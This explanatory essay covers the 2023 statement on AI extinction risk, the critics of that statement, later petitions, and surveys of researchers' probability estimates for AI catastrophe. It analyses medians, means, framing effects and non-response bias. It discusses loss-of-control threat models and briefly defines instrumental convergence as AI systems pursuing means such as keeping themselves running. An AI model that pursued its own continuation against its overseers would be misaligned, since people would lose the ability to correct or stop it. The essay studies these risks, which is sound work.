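A petition is more useful than a survey when the group is small and everyone knows who belongs to it. Two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for neural networks signed the 2023 extinction statement, as did the heads of three leading AI companies. Michael and colleagues promised their respondents privacy, so their survey can't show what any particular expert thinks.

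### The critics and the organizers' answers

The main complaint in 2023 was that the statement drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed critics' examples, including exploited labor, stolen data, and the energy and other resources AI consumes. Lajoie and Sridhar, AI researchers in Montreal, made a similar case in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*.

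Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, made the most detailed argument. They wrote that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signers believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centers at once. Lazar and his coauthors thought most signers instead believed that such a danger would require an unpredictable scientific breakthrough. In that case, governments should first deal with harms they can already reduce, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments and companies. They also argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI was far more likely to cause any harm a rogue AI might do, and would cause it much sooner.

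Hendrycks replied to the general complaint by saying that societies can work on several risks at once. He added that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. This answers the demand for urgency fairly well, since there can be good reason to prepare early for a danger that is decades away. It doesn't settle whether warnings about extinction take attention from other problems, which depends on how politicians and journalists spend their limited time. At least among the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022, there was little sign of such a trade-off, since those who took AGI seriously also tended to worry about carbon emissions and misuse.

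Other critics suspected the companies' motives. Lazar and colleagues warned against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters", and argued that the rules these companies proposed would entrench their power. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the tech writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the center's funding opaque, and that the center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about it. The newspaper also compared the campaign with Facebook's earlier habit of asking for regulation and then getting a say in how lawmakers wrote it. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies kept releasing a technology they feared so much, arguing that people have more control over AI than over a tsunami.

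Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their fears only in private. Critics who suspected commercial motives had a point about Altman, who supported government licenses for the makers of large models and ran a company that could afford to get one. But commercial interest doesn't explain why Hinton signed, since he had left Google that month to speak more freely. It is an even weaker explanation for the 36% who considered an AI catastrophe plausible, since that figure came from a mostly academic sample surveyed six months before ChatGPT was released.

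The statement was also vague. Lazar and colleagues thought "risk of extinction from AI" implied a rogue machine and left out people who misuse AI. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the signers limited themselves to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on the threat or how to stop it. *Existential Risk?*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called for a conversation about realistic risks, though its author respected some of the signers. The organizers accepted vagueness to get many signatures, and as a result governments could welcome the statement without having to do anything in particular.

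Lazar and colleagues also wanted groups that were underrepresented among the signers to have more influence. In the 2022 survey, women and minorities were more likely to find an AI catastrophe plausible, so the worry was not limited to the powerful men critics had in mind. But these respondents may have pictured different catastrophes from the ones that worried Altman.

The argument over priorities continued after 2023. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) conceded that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argued that society should address more urgent harms first, because researchers had limited resources. It also cited evidence that progress had slowed, but the mathematical results of 2026 have since made that evidence outdated.

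### More specific demands since 2023

Later public statements asked for more than treating AI risk as a priority. In a September 2024 letter reported by Fortune (2024), scientists called for more international cooperation and for ethical norms for AI engineers like those for doctors. They wanted governments to treat AI as a global public good. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviors of AI that no country would allow. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. David Krueger, who suggested the one-sentence format for the 2023 statement, has since founded Evitable, a nonprofit that wants an immediate and indefinite international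 moratorium on AI development.

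## Later surveys that asked how likely extinction or catastrophe is

People who call a catastrophe "plausible" may have different probabilities in mind. A survey that asks for a probability records those differences, but researchers then have to summarize hundreds of answers, and the usual summaries can leave very different impressions.

Suppose ten researchers give these chances of human extinction from AI, in percent:

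$$0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 5,\ 5,\ 10,\ 20,\ 40,\ 60$$

The median, the middle of the ordered list, is 5%. The mean is 14.4%, because the two most worried people's answers account for 100 of the 144 percentage points in the total. 40% of the group gave at least 10%. A newspaper could correctly report that the typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty risk, that the average estimate is about one in seven, or that four in ten researchers see a risk of at least one in ten. If the most worried person had said 90% instead of 60%, only the mean would change. If the person who said 10% had said 9%, the share giving at least 10% would fall to 30%, and the mean would hardly change.

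### The AI authors surveyed in 2023

Between 5 and 24 October 2023, Grace and colleagues ran a paid survey of AI researchers. They invited around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and about 15% responded, for a total of 2,778.

Most respondents answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", on the assumption that HLMI would exist. The results below come from Grace and colleagues.

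| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

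In one place, Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share giving *more than* 10%. That can't be right for the loss-of-control question, because the median answer was 10% and at most half of the answers can be above the median.

The loss-of-control answers are also odd because their mean was about three points higher than the mean for the broadest question. It should have been lower, since extinction through loss of control is only one of the outcomes that the broadest question covers. Different people answered the two questions, but with samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which would be a framing effect.

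The question on HLMI's long-run outcome had the lowest mean, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100% among extinction and four other outcomes. Even on this question, some respondents were both optimistic and worried, as some NLP researchers had been. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

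### AI Impacts' survey of 2022

AI Impacts had run nearly the same survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022, starting around when the NLP survey ended. It went to authors at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people, or 17%, responded. According to Grace and colleagues, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 14%. Only 149 people answered the broad extinction question, and their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 15.7%.

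So NLP researchers were not unusual in 2022 for taking an AI catastrophe seriously. But the 48% and the 36% measure different things, because AI Impacts told respondents to assume HLMI would exist and set no deadline. Someone who expected HLMI in 2150 could give it a 10% chance of ending in disaster and still disagree that a catastrophe was plausible this century.

These answers changed little between the two surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean on the broad extinction question only rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In 2019, other researchers had surveyed 524 machine-learning authors and found a median of 2% for such an outcome.

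AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025 and had not appeared on AI Impacts' blog by January 2026.

Newer surveys of AI researchers have asked different questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats were not the main concern. But a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something more likely. In the 2023 AI-author survey, 86% considered AI-generated false information a substantial or extreme concern.

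*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of AI authors said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said this of faster progress. The difference may reflect growing concern, but the two questions were not the same, and neither was about how likely a catastrophe is.

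### Whether worried people were more likely to answer

Critics of AI Impacts' surveys suspect that people who fear AI were more willing to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients had no reason to expect questions about extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few people left after seeing those questions. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which is a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers in the sample. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

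These replies are good support for the median but weaker support for the mean. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while the answers on either side of it change a lot. In the ten-person example, removing the most worried researcher leaves the median at 5% but cuts the mean from 14.4% to 9.3%. The reply about people leaving early is also more convincing for 2023 than for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

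Grace's team could partly measure who was missing from its survey. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but they gave higher median chances of extinction or disempowerment, so better coverage of Asia would probably have raised AI Impacts' figures. The same gap may have affected the 36%, since the NLP survey reached very few researchers in Asia.

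In a February 2026 poll, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, asked attendees for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI authors. The attendees were a strongly selected group, because someone who thought the risk negligible would probably have chosen other work. The poll therefore shows the views of that community, not those of AI researchers in general.

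In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) got even higher estimates from the audience of a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares cowrote. They adapted AI Impacts' broad extinction question, adding that respondents should assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

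### Whether 5% means 5%

Another criticism is that people who consider extinction nearly impossible may write 1% or 5% because a question about percentages makes them think of whole numbers. The evidence comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. When it asked for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. It showed other people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. The ratio between the two is

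$$0.05 \div \frac{1}{15{,}000{,}000} = 750{,}000$$

These respondents were college graduates with no special knowledge of AI, so the experiment doesn't show that AI researchers would change their answers as much. It also changed the format and supplied examples at the same time. The lightning example may have caused most of the change in answers by suggesting what a small risk looks like.

Grace argued in her post for AI Impacts that someone who really meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She added that many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers than people who hadn't. She also knew of no other study that had found such a large effect from asking for percentages instead of odds. These are reasonable points, but nobody has shown that percentages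 produce more accurate answers than odds do.

People with practice in forecasting tend to give lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament of superforecasters and subject experts that ran from June to October 2022, overlapping with the NLP survey. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. These figures are for extinction alone, but AI Impacts' questions also counted permanent disempowerment. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of her respondents' 5% was for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

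### Familiarity with safety research

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied why AI experts' estimates of this risk range from almost zero to 99%. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Roughly ten were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program. Respondents rated how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four safety-research concepts. They also rated nine statements about AI before and after reading a short article.

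Many respondents were unfamiliar with the safety concepts. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Field says in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the idea, but this seems to be the share who knew it at least fairly well.

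Opinions fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can always turn off, and others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with safety concepts. Field suggests that better explanations of those concepts would help.

This doesn't show that the worried experts are right. People who already fear AI are more likely to read safety research, and people who find the first paper silly probably won't read a second. Similarly, people who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are more likely to believe in astrology, but that is no evidence for astrology. A skeptic could also cite Field's data against the worried experts, because the safety researchers knew less than their colleagues about some machine-learning concepts. The pattern may also depend heavily on the ten or so safety researchers,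 who need the vocabulary for their jobs and mostly took those jobs because they were concerned. Before the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much audience members knew about the subject and how much risk they saw.

Field's results also show that agreement with a statement can reveal little. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

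### Forecasts of specific harms

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP panel's forecasts from 19 May to 10 June 2026, which avoid some of this vagueness by specifying the damage. For one question, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. The question's threshold is far lower than nuclear war, since a single plane crash can kill more than 50 people.

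Another question was about a much more severe outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Today that would be more than 800 million people. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI progressed up to 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

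The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. If progress is rapid, the median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from *any* cause by 2100, so these experts saw AI as the main danger in that case.

The experts' overall estimate also depends on how likely they think each kind of progress is, so neither row gives it. Someone who accepted the medians for 2100 and thought progress would be either slow or rapid, with equal probability, would estimate 6%.

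The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) asked national security experts to compare the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. It found that 61% put the probability at or above their threshold. This gives more information about what they would tolerate than "plausible" does, but it doesn't distinguish someone with a threshold of 0.1% from someone with a threshold of 20%.

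No event has yet shown whether these forecasts are too high or too low, and even a century without a catastrophe would not prove a 5% forecast wrong.

### Which results can be compared with the 36%

| Population | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327 NLP researchers | May–June 2022 | AI decisions cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% called it plausible |
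| 559 NeurIPS and ICML authors | June–August 2022 | Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | None | Median 5%, mean 14%; 48% gave at least 10% |
| AI experts in the forecasting tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI authors | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 47% gave at least 10% |
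| 655 AI authors | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4%; 41% gave at least 10% |
| 59 attendees of an existential-risk summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 89 people at a Harvard book talk, before it began | March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies are largely unimpeded | None | Median in the 40–60% band |
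| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

No row is directly comparable to the 36%. The NeurIPS and ICML authors are closest in date and profession. LEAP's question is closest in outcome and deadline, but the panel answered it four years later and included economists and policy researchers. People attended the summit and the book talk because they were interested in the danger, so those results can't be used to check the 36%.

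The most useful comparison is with the 655 AI authors who were asked about the next 100 years, because their answers hint at what "plausible" meant. Of these, 41% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar. A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is a lower bar, so presumably at least as many would have given it a 10% chance. Either some NLP researchers in 2022 thought the chance was 10% or more but declined to call it plausible, or NLP researchers were less worried than other AI authors, or the word "decisions" led some of them to disagree.
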